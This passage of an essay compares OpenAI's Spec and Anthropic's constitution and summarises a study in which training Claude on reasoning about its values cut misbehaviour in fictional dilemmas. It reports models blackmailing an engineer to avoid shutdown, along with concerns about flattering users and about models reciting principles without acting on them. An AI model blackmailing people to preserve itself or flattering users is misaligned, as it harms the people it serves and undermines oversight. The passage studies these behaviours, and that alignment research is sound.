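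A system that relies on judgment, like one that learns from pushes, may infer a preference nobody has. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as her decision not to send it.

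OpenAI requires users to state some preferences explicitly. They can shift a model's tone without mentioning it, but they have to ask if they want it to argue for one side. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this with criticism of chatbots that flatter their users. A model that learned from every sign of approval could easily infer that a user wanted flattery, and the user might never notice the change, whereas an explicit request leaves a record the user can check.

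A public specification lets people dispute a written rule before it affects them, which they can't do with thousands of other people's edits. Jeon and colleagues raise a related concern that adapting a robot to each user takes control away from its designers, which may be fine for a home robot but not for a car.

OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules will capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Its examples include communicating uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises. These look more like skills than preferences that are hard to describe. "Don't surprise me" is as clear as "plug in the charger", and in both cases the hard part is doing it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so a model that behaves badly may have had good instructions but not enough training.

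### Reasons and cases in training Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a description of how they should behave, which it calls a constitution. An earlier version concentrated on explicit principles, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic says the current version explains the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them.

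In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons help. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

| What they trained the model on | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
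| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations were much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. This result resembles the example of the robot that could apply its owner's stated reason in a new room.

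The reasons may not explain the whole improvement. Claude produced the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the answers in other ways. The drop from 15% to 3% is a cleaner comparison because both sets used similar dilemmas, but the instructions used to elicit the reasoning also included being open and respecting rules.

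The bigger limitation for the question about words is that the experiment used only text. The conversations about similar dilemmas demonstrated good behaviour, and nobody corrected Claude as it was going wrong. So the result is evidence against the idea that examples always teach more than explanations, but the experiment didn't compare explanations with corrections.

It doesn't show that a written statement of principles is enough, either, because the advice conversations were themselves examples of someone reasoning well. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, followed by ordinary conversations. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, which is still high. They think it works best to teach principles and demonstrate good behaviour together, and that neither replaces reinforcement learning.

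They also worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, which is close to Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how. Models that remembered more of the constitution did tend to blackmail less. But even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

The preference in these tests was also unusually easy to state. No amount of blackmail is acceptable, so "Don't blackmail anyone" leaves no question of degree, such as how far the cup should be from the laptop. But the constitution also covers questions of degree, such as how to balance honesty with compassion. In the Axios article, Anthropic's Amanda Askell talks about telling people things that are hard to hear without being harsh. Most people would agree with that aim and still disagree about how blunt to be with a friend whose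 novel isn't very good. Someone who softened two lines of Claude's reply and left the rest alone would give Claude some evidence about how blunt to be.
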